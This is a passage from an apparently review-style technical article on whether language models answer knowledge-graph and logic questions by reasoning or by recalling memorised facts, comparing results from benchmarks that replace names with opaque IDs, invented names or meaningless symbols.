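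The subtraction also assumes that the two losses add up, which *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), a study of systems that search in several rounds, gives reason to doubt. When the system kept searching for unanswered parts of a question, it missed less evidence, but it more often settled on answers too early and more often declined to answer. Total error fell by much less than the improvement in search would suggest. So a loss of 15 points outside the gold-path condition doesn't mean that perfect search would restore 15 points.

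The method is unreliable for weak systems. On GPT-5-mini, KARPA scored just 44.3% with real names, so it had much less to lose before reaching chance. It lost 8.3 points, barely more than the 7.8 points lost with the gold path, so subtracting one from the other would attribute nearly all of KARPA's loss to reasoning. Jo and Choi also give no error bars. With 1,055 questions, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way for a score near 60% and 2 points for one near 90%, so the difference between the two models' gold-path losses could be partly chance.

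### Recall as a backup

The remaining 15.1 points may come from losing access to memorised answers rather than from worse search. When GPT-5-mini saw real names, it could answer two thirds of the questions without the graph, so it could often still answer correctly after a failed search, whereas with IDs it had to guess.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of questions on which the search finds the right path. Suppose the model does as well as in the gold-path condition when the search succeeds, and as well as in the closed-book condition when it fails. Then

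score = f × (gold-path score) + (1 − f) × (closed-book score)

With real names, this gives 82.5 = 97.9f + 66.6(1 − f), so f is 0.51. With IDs, it gives 59.6 = 90.1f + 25.7(1 − f), so f is 0.53. On these assumptions, the search worked about equally well with and without names, and all the rest of the loss came from losing the backup. The same calculation for FlatHolistic on Qwen3-32B gives an f of 0.45 with names and 0.47 with IDs.

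Now suppose the model always relies on what the search returns, and so scores only 25.7% after a failed search even with real names. Then f is 0.79 with names and still 0.53 with IDs, which would mean the search is much worse with IDs. The four scores fit either account.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. With real names, models scored lower using ToG and KARPA than they did without any graph, and Jo and Choi suggest that wrong paths overrode answers the models could have recalled correctly. That counts against recall being a perfect backup. Counting how often the search found the right path under each kind of name would help settle this. Jo and Choi score the retrieved paths but don't report the scores separately for names and IDs.

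### One world under two sets of names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, used invented names in place of IDs. They turned 161,000 Wikidata facts into two collections of over 6,000 documents each, with the same facts in nearly the same sentences. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the city of Toronto and the University of Toronto in one collection become Caleb Ardent, Metrovale and the University of Metrovale in the other. A reader can still tell people from cities and see which names belong together. Gu and colleagues also shifted all dates by the same amount, which preserves their order.

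To help prevent leaks, they had a language model write each document with the invented names first, so that it would have no outside facts to add, and then put in the real names. They also told a model that the names were false, asked it to guess who or what each page was about, and deleted every page whose subject it identified.

They define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

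where P is performance on the same task with each set of names. A gap of 20 means that the system scored 20 points higher with real names. Gu and colleagues interpret the gap as the contribution of parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the model's weights. This is convincing in the closed-book condition, where recall is almost the only possible source of an answer. Once a system searches, the gap also includes any help that familiar names give to the search.

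There are 1,200 questions with two to four steps, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The measure is F1 over words, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the right one. Gu and colleagues tested each model in four conditions:

- closed-book
- one-step retrieval, where the system searches once and then answers
- interleaved retrieval, where the model alternates between a step of reasoning and a new search
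- supplied documents, where the model receives ten documents that include all the necessary ones

| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
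| Supplied documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

A single search raised all the scores but widened the gap between real and invented names, because it helped more with real ones. Interleaved retrieval narrowed the gap. When given the documents, the models did slightly better on the invented world. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern, with gaps of −10.3 and −9.2 with the documents. Gu and colleagues suggest that recalled facts about real entities can distract a model from the text.

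This is stronger evidence than the gold-path condition in HiddenPathQA, since the models had to pick two to four relevant documents out of ten and connect them. The result is also more favourable, as GPT-5-mini gained 2.0 points here but lost 7.8 in HiddenPathQA with the path supplied. The invented names here look like names and show what kind of thing they stand for, and the model's reasoning was set to medium this time. Either difference could explain the better result.

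If the models read both worlds equally well, the gap in the retrieval conditions must have another source. Gu and colleagues name retrieval quality as a main one. With GPT-5-mini and one-step retrieval, the first five results contained 56.1% of the necessary documents for the real world and 45.0% for the invented one. Interleaved retrieval raised these figures to 58.9% and 52.2%, and the F1 gap narrowed along with the retrieval gap.

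Worse retrieval doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with interleaved retrieval, the retrieval figures differed by only 3.1 points (60.6% and 57.5%), but F1 differed by 8.5. The most likely reason is again that the model can fall back on memorised facts when retrieval misses something. If a system finds that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver but misses the page on the city's name, the model may well know about George Vancouver, whereas it can't fill in the same step for an invented city. However, these retrieval figures are averages, and two systems with similar averages can differ in how often they find every document a question needs.

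### How familiar names help a search

Memorised facts can also affect which passages a search finds. A dense retriever converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. Developers usually build these retrievers from language models, which have already memorised many facts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether those facts affect the ranking.

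They wrote pairs of one-sentence passages with the same subject and relation but different answers. For each pair, they measured how much more probability the underlying model assigned to the usual answer than to the alternative before it was given either passage. This preference predicted which passage the retriever would score higher for all eight retrievers, over 1,000 pairs each, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. In a harder version, the passage with the usual answer expressed the wrong relation, so a good retriever should always have ranked it lower. The correlations were still positive, at 0.13 to 0.30.

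To some extent, then, a retriever favours text that matches the answer the model has already learned. This helps when that answer is right, as it usually is for well-known facts, but not when the names are new. Avigad and colleagues did not test invented names, and their template sentences are much simpler than real documents, so it is unclear how much of the retrieval loss in SynthWorlds this could explain. Still, a loss in finding facts may itself come from the model having no memorised answer to recall.

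Gu and colleagues also studied search without a retriever. A model had up to 30 steps to get from one page to another by clicking links, and the shortest route never took more than 11. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links on each page, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, it succeeded in 52.3% and 30.6%. Across six models, the gap between real and invented names was 15.4 to 31.0 points with links only and 9.1 to 21.7 points when the models could also read the pages.

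The text helped mostly in the invented world, but it couldn't replace the facts the models had memorised about the real one. A page doesn't show where its links lead after the next click. A model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area can recall that Ghent is in Belgium and click on Ghent. Gu and colleagues measured the share of steps in which the models' written reasoning mentioned something that hadn't appeared on any page so far. With links only, the share was 48% for GPT-5-mini and 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the text, it fell to 35% and 15%. Gemini's share fell much further, but its gap between the real and invented worlds shrank by only 7.0 points, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5-mini. The counts show that the models use recalled facts to navigate, but are a poor measure of how much those facts help.

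### Why one benchmark found almost no loss

In KG-LLM-Bench, Markowitz and colleagues found that models answered 38.5% of questions correctly with real country names and 38.3% with pseudonyms. This difference of 0.2 points is an average over seven models, five tasks with 100 questions each, and five text formats.

| Task | Real names (%) | Pseudonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a triple is in the graph | 86.2 | 85.1 |
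| Count an entity's relations of one type | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Count neighbours that have a given property | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Find the entity with the most links | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| Find the shortest path between two entities | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, because a model can't recall a count that covers only the 200 triples in its input. They suggest that scores may have been better with pseudonyms because recall did harm when the task was to find the entity with the most links. A model that sees familiar countries may guess a large or famous one.

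The shortest-path task is a partial exception. Any shortest path from the full graph counted as correct, even if it was missing from the sample, so a model could occasionally have been right from recall. Relative to the task's low scores, real names helped more here than on any other task. But most of the difference came from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and there were only 100 questions, so this is weak evidence of recall. Models also differed in ways the overall average does not show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 47.2% to 50.2% with pseudonyms, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 38.3% to 35.7%.

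A null result is evidence against reliance on recall only if recall could have raised the score. Markowitz and colleagues do not report a closed-book run, which would have shown whether it could. Their result still suggests that unfamiliar names by themselves did little harm to counting and lookup, which agrees with the result of the supplied-documents condition in SynthWorlds.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a case at the opposite extreme, in which the model had to recall which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. Replacing "Europe" with a numbered tag made the question unanswerable. The paper concludes that the effect of anonymising depends heavily on the question and therefore on the dataset.

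The three benchmarks' results differ much less when compared condition by condition. Each figure below is the number of points lost through renaming.

| Experiment | Closed-book | With search | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenPathQA, GPT-5-mini | 40.9 | 22.9 | 7.8 |
| HiddenPathQA, Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 4.8 |
| SynthWorlds, GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 (one-step), 16.2 (interleaved) | −2.0 |
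| KG-LLM-Bench, seven models | not measured | no search | 0.2 |

SynthWorlds uses F1 and the other two use the share of correct answers, so small differences between rows mean little. The large losses are all in the first two columns, where a model could recall an answer or use names to guide a search. KG-LLM-Bench has an entry only in the last column, where all the losses are small.

### Most of the errors, or most of the loss?

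Some studies of errors seem to give opposite answers. On BRINK, Zhou and colleagues classified about 70% of errors as retrieval failures. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) found nearly the reverse for KET-RAG, a system that builds a knowledge graph from documents and searches it. On three sets of multi-hop questions with real names, the retrieved text contained the right answer for 77–91% of questions, but Llama-3.3-70B answered only 35–78% correctly. In 73–84% of the errors, the answer was in the retrieved text.

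Part of the contrast comes from how the two papers define successful retrieval. Zhou and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only if the system found a path that supports the answer. Zarrinkia and colleagues required only that the answer appear somewhere in about 10,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). A text can mention George Vancouver without saying that the city was named after him, so some of the failures they attributed to reasoning may be cases of missing evidence.

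*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, found that in 87.3% of wrong answers, the system had retrieved the evidence for the final answer at some point. In 58.6%, it had retrieved the evidence for every step of the chain. Reasoning over retrieved facts is evidently a common point of failure even with familiar names. The study also found that searching in rounds can beat receiving the ideal evidence all at once, so a gold-path score isn't always a ceiling, although the subtraction for HiddenPathQA depends on it being one.

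But most errors can occur in reasoning even if replacing names only adds errors in search. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with real names and makes 10 errors in search and 40 in reasoning. With IDs instead of names, it makes 25 errors in search and 40 in reasoning. Reasoning still accounts for 62% of the errors with IDs, but all 15 additional errors come from search. Neither of these two studies compares errors under real and replaced names, so their figures don't rule out that almost all of the renaming loss arises before the model has the facts.

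## Can models apply rules to symbols that mean nothing?

In HiddenPathQA and SynthWorlds, models lost little or nothing from renaming once they had the facts, but both benchmarks kept the meaning of the relations. A stricter test also replaces the relation names and states the rules in the same meaningless symbols. The prompt contains all the facts and rules, so the model needs no retriever and can rely only on their form.

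Models from 2023 did badly on this test. GPT-4o, from 2024, did about as well with random strings as with real words on short derivations, though the rules in that experiment came from a public standard that was probably in its training data. Misleading words and long chains of inference still caused errors in many models.

### Rules learned from invented facts

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) avoided familiar words by training a model from scratch on triples made only of artificial strings. The model was BERT, a 2018 design for filling in missing words. For each of six rules, they built a separate training set in which half of the 500 relations followed the rule and the other half linked things at random. They withheld a tenth of the facts that the rule implied and tested whether the model could complete them. The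 examples below use words for readability, but the training data contained only artificial strings.

| Rule | Example | Precision on withheld facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle ⇔ Michelle married Barack | 98.4 |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly ⇔ a bird is able to fly | 98.3 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer ⇔ soccer thrills John | 87.2 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal ⇒ a dog has hair | 80.5 |
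| Negation | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 20.5 |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep ∧ sheep are faster than snails ⇒ leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

The score for symmetry is misleading because BERT treated every relation as symmetric. When Kassner and colleagues took a random fact (e, r, f) and tested the model on the missing entity in (f, r, ?), it predicted e in nearly 100% of cases. They considered this test partly unfair because the training data contained no evidence that any relation was not symmetric. They then added relations with many counterexamples, but the model still recognised only 14.85% of the withheld facts about these relations as non-symmetric. A test limited to true symmetric facts would not have revealed this problem.

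Composition is the only one of the six rules with two premises, and BERT learned it only after Kassner and colleagues added facts that gave the entities more context. However, the premises appeared only in the training data, so BERT had to recall both from its weights and then combine them. Its earlier failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can combine two facts in its prompt.

### Family trees without the words

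In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), Tang, Zheng and colleagues put the facts and rules in the prompt. They used ten artificial family trees, each with 26 people and roughly 35 basic facts about who is whose parent and who is male or female. Rules defined 28 further relations, from "father" to "daughter of a cousin". For each tree, they gave models 300 true and 300 false statements to judge.

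The symbolic version replaces the relation names with r1, r2 and so on. One of the paper's examples looks like this in both versions:

- **Facts with names:** parentOf(Leonie, Emily), parentOf(Emily, Nico), female(Leonie)
- **Rule with names:** parentOf(A, B) ∧ parentOf(B, C) ∧ female(A) ⇒ grandmotherOf(A, C)
- **Facts with symbols:** r3(Leonie, Emily), r3(Emily, Nico), r2(Leonie)
- **Rule with symbols:** r3(A, B) ∧ r3(B, C) ∧ r2(A) ⇒ r8(A, C)

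Replacing the relation names with symbols changes the conclusion from "Leonie is Nico's grandmother" to r8(Leonie, Nico), but the derivation follows the same steps.

Answering directly, ChatGPT judged 66.1% of statements correctly with names and 52.6% with symbols, where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-4 scored 79.2% with names and 68.8% with symbols. A few worked examples raised its score with names to 91.1% but not its score with symbols, which was 67.6%. A program that applied the rules scored 100%. Tang and colleagues concluded that the models rely on associations between words and do not reason formally.

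Part of the gap comes from the format of the facts. Each version used whichever format worked better, usually everyday English for names and logical notation for symbols. On one tree, ChatGPT scored 69.3% with names in English and 52.6% with symbols in notation, a difference of 16.7 points. With both versions in notation, the difference was only 8.8 points (61.4% and 52.6%). Names still helped, but much of their advantage came from being in ordinary sentences.

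An appendix separates the names of the people from the names of the relations. The figures are ChatGPT's percentages of correct judgements.

| Names replaced | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 66.1 |
| People only | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| Relations only | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| People and relations | 57.5 | 55.6 |

When ChatGPT answered directly, replacing the relation names lowered its score by 14.8 points, about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Replacing the people's names lowered it by 5.7 points. ChatGPT scored higher with both replaced than with only the relation names replaced, but that difference is probably due to chance. The figures seem to come from a single tree, and with 600 statements the sampling error is about 4 points either way.

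If the loss of 5.7 points is real, recall can't explain it, because the people are fictional and the model has no memorised facts about them. The loss may occur because most of the names indicate sex. A model can infer from Leonie's name that she is probably female without finding the fact in the list, but it can't infer this from e1.

### Why relation names matter more

A model that knows the word "grandmother" doesn't need a definition to work out that Leonie is Nico's grandmother. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by deleting all the rules from the prompt. With the relations named, GPT-4 scored 90.0% with the rules and 90.4% without them, while ChatGPT scored 71.8% and 70.1%. Although the named and symbolic versions have the same logical form, the models could evidently do the named version with rules from their own training, whereas in the symbolic version they had to find the relevant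 rule in the prompt and follow it.

Written rules sometimes lowered accuracy. On one family tree, Tang and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the facts relevant to each statement, and it scored 72.7% with the rules and 78.2% without. In one case, Emilia was the parent of Alina, who was the parent of Lea. Without the rules, ChatGPT correctly concluded that Lea was Emilia's granddaughter. When applying the written rule, it mixed up who was whose parent and answered that the conclusion didn't follow.

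They also asked models to work out the rules from the facts. GPT-4 found 52.5% of the rules with names and 9.3% with symbols. But it could write many of the named rules from memory, and in a related test it still found 35.7% with the facts removed. On one tree with symbols, ChatGPT went from finding 2 of the 28 rules (7.1%) to 19 (67.9%) when it received only the facts relevant to each rule. So its main difficulty with symbols in this task was picking out the relevant facts rather than seeing a pattern in them. The same help barely changed its accuracy in judging individual statements, which stayed between 50% and 60%.

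Replacing words with IDs had little effect in a task where the meaning of those words was no help. ProofWriter is a set of artificial problems with arbitrary rules and facts, such as "The dog needs the squirrel", so knowing what a squirrel is doesn't help solve them. Tang and colleagues kept the verbs but replaced the animals and adjectives with IDs. When ChatGPT answered directly, it scored 69.0% on the easiest problems with words and 69.1% with IDs.

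Given these results, a high score on a test that renames only entities doesn't show that a model can follow unfamiliar rules, though such a test is suitable for detecting recalled facts about particular people or places. In BRINK's gold-path check, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.88 on the family graph, where the people had no public identity but relations such as uncleOf stayed readable. In Tang's tests, ChatGPT, a model of the same generation, scored close to chance on family relations called r3 and r8. The tasks differ in other ways, since BRINK's check also supplied the one rule that applied, but readable relation names probably account for some of GPT-3.5-turbo's success. Models will probably do worse on a company database whose columns are named with cryptic codes than on a benchmark with readable names.

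### One derivation in two vocabularies

Hosokawa, Chakraborty and Morita (2025), in *Assessing Logical Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on RDF Schema, or RDFS, a public standard for describing the types and relations in a knowledge graph. Two of its rules are enough for a short derivation:

- **Domain rule:** if relation i has domain X, and a is linked to b by i, then a has type X.
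- **Subclass rule:** if X is a subclass of Y, and a has type X, then a has type Y.

The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, about a person who lives in Boulder, Colorado. The subclass fact and the random strings are illustrative.

| Step | Real vocabulary | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Given | residence has domain Person | k3Vq81zT has domain m7Xp02Lw |
| Given | Camille_Leblanc-Bazinet, residence, Boulder,_Colorado | b9Rt44Qe, k3Vq81zT, w5Hn63Ya |
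| Given | Person is a subclass of Agent | m7Xp02Lw is a subclass of d6Jc18Us |
| Domain rule | Camille_Leblanc-Bazinet has type Person | b9Rt44Qe has type m7Xp02Lw |
| Subclass rule | Camille_Leblanc-Bazinet has type Agent | b9Rt44Qe has type d6Jc18Us |

A model can guess from the name that Camille is a person, without using the domain rule. The string b9Rt44Qe gives no clue to its type, so a model that names the type correctly must have used the facts in the prompt.

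Hosokawa and colleagues used six rules singly and in combinations of two or three. In the easiest condition, the prompt merged the necessary rules into one. In the hardest, it listed all six rules and the model had to choose which to apply. The researchers computed F1 by comparing the model's triples with the output of a standard reasoning program.

They also used several altered vocabularies. In one, real words of the right type appear in random combinations, so that a person may live in the wrong city. In another, they shuffled all the terms so that none kept its original place, and a city could end up where a relation belongs. A further version of the shuffled data follows the usual spelling conventions, such as a capital letter for classes and a small one for relations. These are the F1 scores for combinations of three rules:

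| Vocabulary | GPT-4o, merged rule | GPT-4o, choosing from six | GPT-4o mini, merged rule | GPT-4o mini, choosing from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real facts | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Random strings | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Real words, random combinations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled terms, usual spelling | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Shuffled terms | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

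GPT-4o did as well with random strings as with real facts. GPT-4o mini scored 8 points lower with random strings when it had to choose the rules, but no lower with the merged rule. Both models did worst on the shuffled terms, and correcting the spelling recovered some of the loss. Wrong cues about what kind of thing a term stands for therefore did more harm than no cues.

Real words can also lead a model to conclusions that the facts don't support. From the two facts about Camille, GPT-4o mini correctly inferred that she is a person, but it added that Boulder is a "Residence". The prompt contained no fact about the type of thing a residence must be. The model made one up from the relation's name, which would be much harder with a meaningless name like k3Vq81zT.

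This is good evidence that the broad conclusion of 2023 no longer holds, at least for short derivations. GPT-4o could apply rules to strings it could not have associated with anything. But newer models may not be the only reason for the better result. The words "domain" and "subclass" kept their meaning in every version, and a model trained on much of the web has probably read the RDFS rules many times. The rules in Tang's trees used only arbitrary symbols, and the model had to find the relevant ones among dozens of facts and rules. A fairer comparison would test GPT-4o or a newer model on those same trees.

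The standard's familiarity matters even more in tests that don't supply the premises. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models on 58,981 questions drawn from 40 ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 92.6% at identifying the stated class of an individual thing, but 77.5% when the class had to be inferred. It scored 68.4% on true-or-false questions in a formal logic, where guessing gives 50%.

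Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a weakness in symbolic reasoning, and the lower scores on inferred facts fit that view. But the prompts contained only instructions, questions and answer options, in the ontologies' real vocabulary. A model could therefore fail because it didn't know a link in the chain, or succeed because it had memorised the conclusion. In the paper's example, the Plant Ontology classes the seed coat under seed and seed under plant embryo, which implies that a seed coat is a plant embryo. A model that relied on ordinary botany would reject this, since a seed contains an embryo and isn't one. That answer wouldn't show poor reasoning, because the prompt didn't include the ontology's statements.

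### Syllogisms about genes

Replacing names made no clear difference in a study of biomedical reasoning. In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) generated arguments from Reactome, a database of the biological pathways that human genes take part in. In a typical argument, the premises are that every member of one pathway also belongs to a second, and that the gene PSMC5 belongs to the first. The model has to decide whether PSMC5 must also belong to the second.

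Wysocka and colleagues compared real gene names with synthetic ones on two forms of argument, using 400 examples of each. The first was the form just described. The second concludes that a gene isn't in the smaller pathway because it isn't in the larger one. The eight open models showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between real and synthetic names. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the argument's structure than on biomedical knowledge, but add that the models may have seen too little about these pathways in training to recall anything.

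The second explanation is hard to rule out. Few readers know what PSMC5 does, so for most purposes the real name is almost an opaque ID. The pathway names, which serve as the predicates in these arguments, stayed the same, and Tang's results suggest that predicates matter more.

Many of the models also scored too low for their accuracy to fall much. Across all 28 argument forms, without worked examples, only one model clearly beat guessing, with 64% accuracy, and some gave almost no usable answers. Accuracy was higher on the simple forward argument, reaching 71–98% with worked examples, so the null result is informative for that form. However, the models were sensitive to rewordings that left the logic unchanged, so they were not reliable reasoners even though the gene names had little effect.

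### Names that contradict the facts

Meaningless names remove the help a model gets from prior knowledge, but familiar names can make its answers worse if the premises contradict that knowledge. Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *ReCogLab* with chains of comparisons, such as "whales are larger than dogs and dogs are larger than minnows, so whales are larger than minnows". They had a model estimate the sizes of 540 objects and used the estimates to write some problems that agreed with the real world and others that contradicted it, for example by making minnows larger than whales. A third version replaced the object names with random five-character strings, as in "3x0Bn are larger than hJp65".

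Models did best when the premises agreed with real-world facts, worse when they used random strings, and worst when they contradicted the facts. This order held across the models, which included GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro. Some scored below 50% on the problems whose premises contradicted the facts. A model that was only guessing would be right about half the time, so these models were probably answering from what they knew about the objects.

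The random strings provide a baseline for measuring how much prior knowledge helps with real premises and how much it hurts with contradictory ones. The improvement on real premises may not come from better reasoning, because a model can answer that whales are larger than minnows without reading the premises. "Larger than" kept its meaning in every version, so the test doesn't show whether a model could apply the same logic to an unfamiliar relation.

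Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues built on, found that both people and language models reason more accurately when the premises fit real-world facts. This weakens Tang's contrast between language models and people, which assumes that people solve such problems symbolically. Few would conclude that a person who makes more mistakes with unfamiliar content can only recall memorised answers, and the same loss of accuracy doesn't justify that conclusion about a model.

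The comparison with people is less useful for defending the use of these models on private data. A hospital applying a rule to patient records needs the right answer every time, and a program that provides this makes no more errors on random strings than on words. Liu and colleagues also caution that people and models might show the same effect through entirely different mechanisms.

Training can reduce the influence of content on models' reasoning. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) tested models on syllogisms whose conclusions agreed or disagreed with world knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy on valid arguments, but only further training on syllogisms removed most of the models' biases without making their answers less consistent.

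Some general-purpose models from 2025 hardly show the bias on this task. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, and six judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so whether or not the content was believable. Few models scored near the average of 81.7%, and the small Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.9%.

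### Puzzles with published solutions

Recall can make a model look much better at long deductions than it is. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested this with the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles, two famous logic puzzles whose solutions are widely available online. Both describe five houses in a row through clues such as "The dog owner drinks coffee". The solver must fill a grid with five categories, such as pets and drinks, and five items in each.

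Beyer and Reed replaced one to five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies, and adjusted the clues to match. In another version, they kept the categories but changed every item, so that yellow might become azure. The replacements were ordinary words, not meaningless symbols, and the logic stayed the same. They scored models by the share of grid cells filled correctly. Random placement gives 20%.

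GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Their scores fell as more of its five categories were replaced, and came close to 20% when all five were new. Scores were also close to 20% when the categories stayed the same but every item in them was new. Reciting a memorised solution would produce that decline, since a model that knew the published grid and guessed everything else would score 84% with one category replaced, 68% with two, and 20% with all five.

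Open models did about as badly on the altered puzzles as on newly generated ones of the same size. On new grids with five categories of five items, Llama-3.3-70B filled 34% of the cells correctly. So the replacement words themselves probably didn't make the altered puzzles hard. They stopped the models from using the memorised solution, and the models couldn't solve the puzzles without it, whatever the names. In the RDFS test, by contrast, GPT-4o could do the task and kept its accuracy when the names were removed.

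The number of reasoning steps seems to be the main obstacle. When Beyer and Reed asked for the position of one item at a time, the models they tested got the first two steps right in every version of the puzzles, including those with all the words replaced. From the third step on, accuracy fell on the altered puzzles, even for the larger models. The RDFS derivations combine at most three rules, so the good results on them are compatible with the poor results on these puzzles.

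The comparison included one model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025. It did well when up to two categories were replaced, but worse when more were. In partly altered puzzles, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly but made mistakes in the changed ones. R1 had most likely remembered the unchanged rows, because the clues connect the rows and deducing the unchanged ones would have required placing many of the new items correctly.

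There were only three altered versions of each kind, and R1's results varied a lot between them. R1 is also nearly two years old, and the models that Hosokawa and Liu tested on random strings are older. These experiments don't show how the reasoning models of 2026 would do on long derivations with arbitrary symbols. The closest recent result is from HiddenPathQA, where GPT-5-mini scored 90.1% when given opaque IDs and the right path, but the relations in those paths had their ordinary names.

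## Are meaningless IDs a neutral substitute for names?

A renaming test works only if replacing a name with an ID stops the model from using what it has memorised about the entity and changes nothing else. If the model recognises the ID, or works out which dataset it comes from, it can still use memorised facts, and the test understates its reliance on recall. If the ID is harder to read or copy than the name, the score falls even when there was nothing to recall, and the test overstates that reliance. With official IDs, recognition is a real risk for well-known things but a small one for most entities in a large graph. With random IDs, the greater risk is that they make the task harder.

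### Official IDs that models have learned

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave models the label of a concept and asked for its official ID. The concepts came from the Gene Ontology (what genes do), Uberon (animal anatomy), ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases) and a sample of Wikidata. In the Gene Ontology, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. Nothing in the labels reveals these numbers, so a model that gives the right ID was almost certainly trained on it. The table shows the percentage of correct IDs for two models from 2023.

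| Source of the IDs | Concepts tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wikidata (sample) | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

These averages hide large differences between common and rare concepts. Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contain both a concept's label and its ID, and divided the concepts into 50 groups by that count. GPT-4 was more accurate on groups with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10 (1 would mean the two orderings agree completely). In some of the groups with the highest counts, it got every Gene Ontology ID right and more than 80% of the ICD-10 codes. The correlations are between group averages, so they don't show that frequency predicts the result for each concept. But they help explain the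 low score for Wikidata, whose IDs rarely appear on web pages next to their labels.

A hospital that replaced the names of common diseases with ICD-10 codes would therefore hide little from such a model. Even a model's mistakes can show some knowledge of the IDs. When GPT-4 gave a wrong Gene Ontology ID, that ID often belonged to a concept whose label was similar to the correct concept's label.

One way to tell a memorised ID from a lucky guess is to repeat the question under different conditions. Bombieri and colleagues repeated their questions in five languages and, separately, at eleven temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. GPT-3.5's answers about the Gene Ontology varied least for the groups of concepts it got right most often. Repeating the same question at zero temperature did not help, because the model repeated its wrong answers too.

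A model that reads a renamed graph has the opposite task of working out the label from the ID. *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* describes its test as going from label to ID, but the prompt in its appendix asks for the label of a given Wikidata ID. GPT-4o correctly labelled 107 of the 200 most common entities, compared with 94 for GPT-3.5 and 45 for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o also recognised 81 of the 100 most common relations, which have their own IDs. On a random sample of 1,000 entities, the best model tested, Llama-3-70B, recognised only 24, all in the more popular half of the sample.

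DBpedia, another public knowledge graph, has IDs that contain ordinary names, such as dbo:Journalist, so replacing labels with these IDs would remove almost no information. In the same study, models completed the triples needed to answer a set of questions, which has a version for each graph. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with DBpedia's readable IDs and 27.3% with Wikidata's Q-numbers. The two graphs also record facts differently, but much of the gap probably comes from facts that the model knows but cannot connect with a Q-number.

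### Why official IDs helped so little in BRINK

In BRINK, the systems did about as well with random IDs as with official ones. The random Wikidata sample suggests why. Most entities in a large graph are obscure, and Llama-3-70B recognised only 2.4% of those in the sample. At that rate, a model would recognise the entity in about 83 of BRINK's 3,465 test questions for Wikidata5m. Recognising an entity would raise the score only if the model also remembered the answer and would otherwise have missed it. GPT-3.5, which three of BRINK's systems used, recognised about twice as many famous entities as Llama-3-70B, but doubling the rate would still change the average score only slightly. Neither of the two studies of IDs tested Freebase, so this explanation is less certain for FB15k-237.

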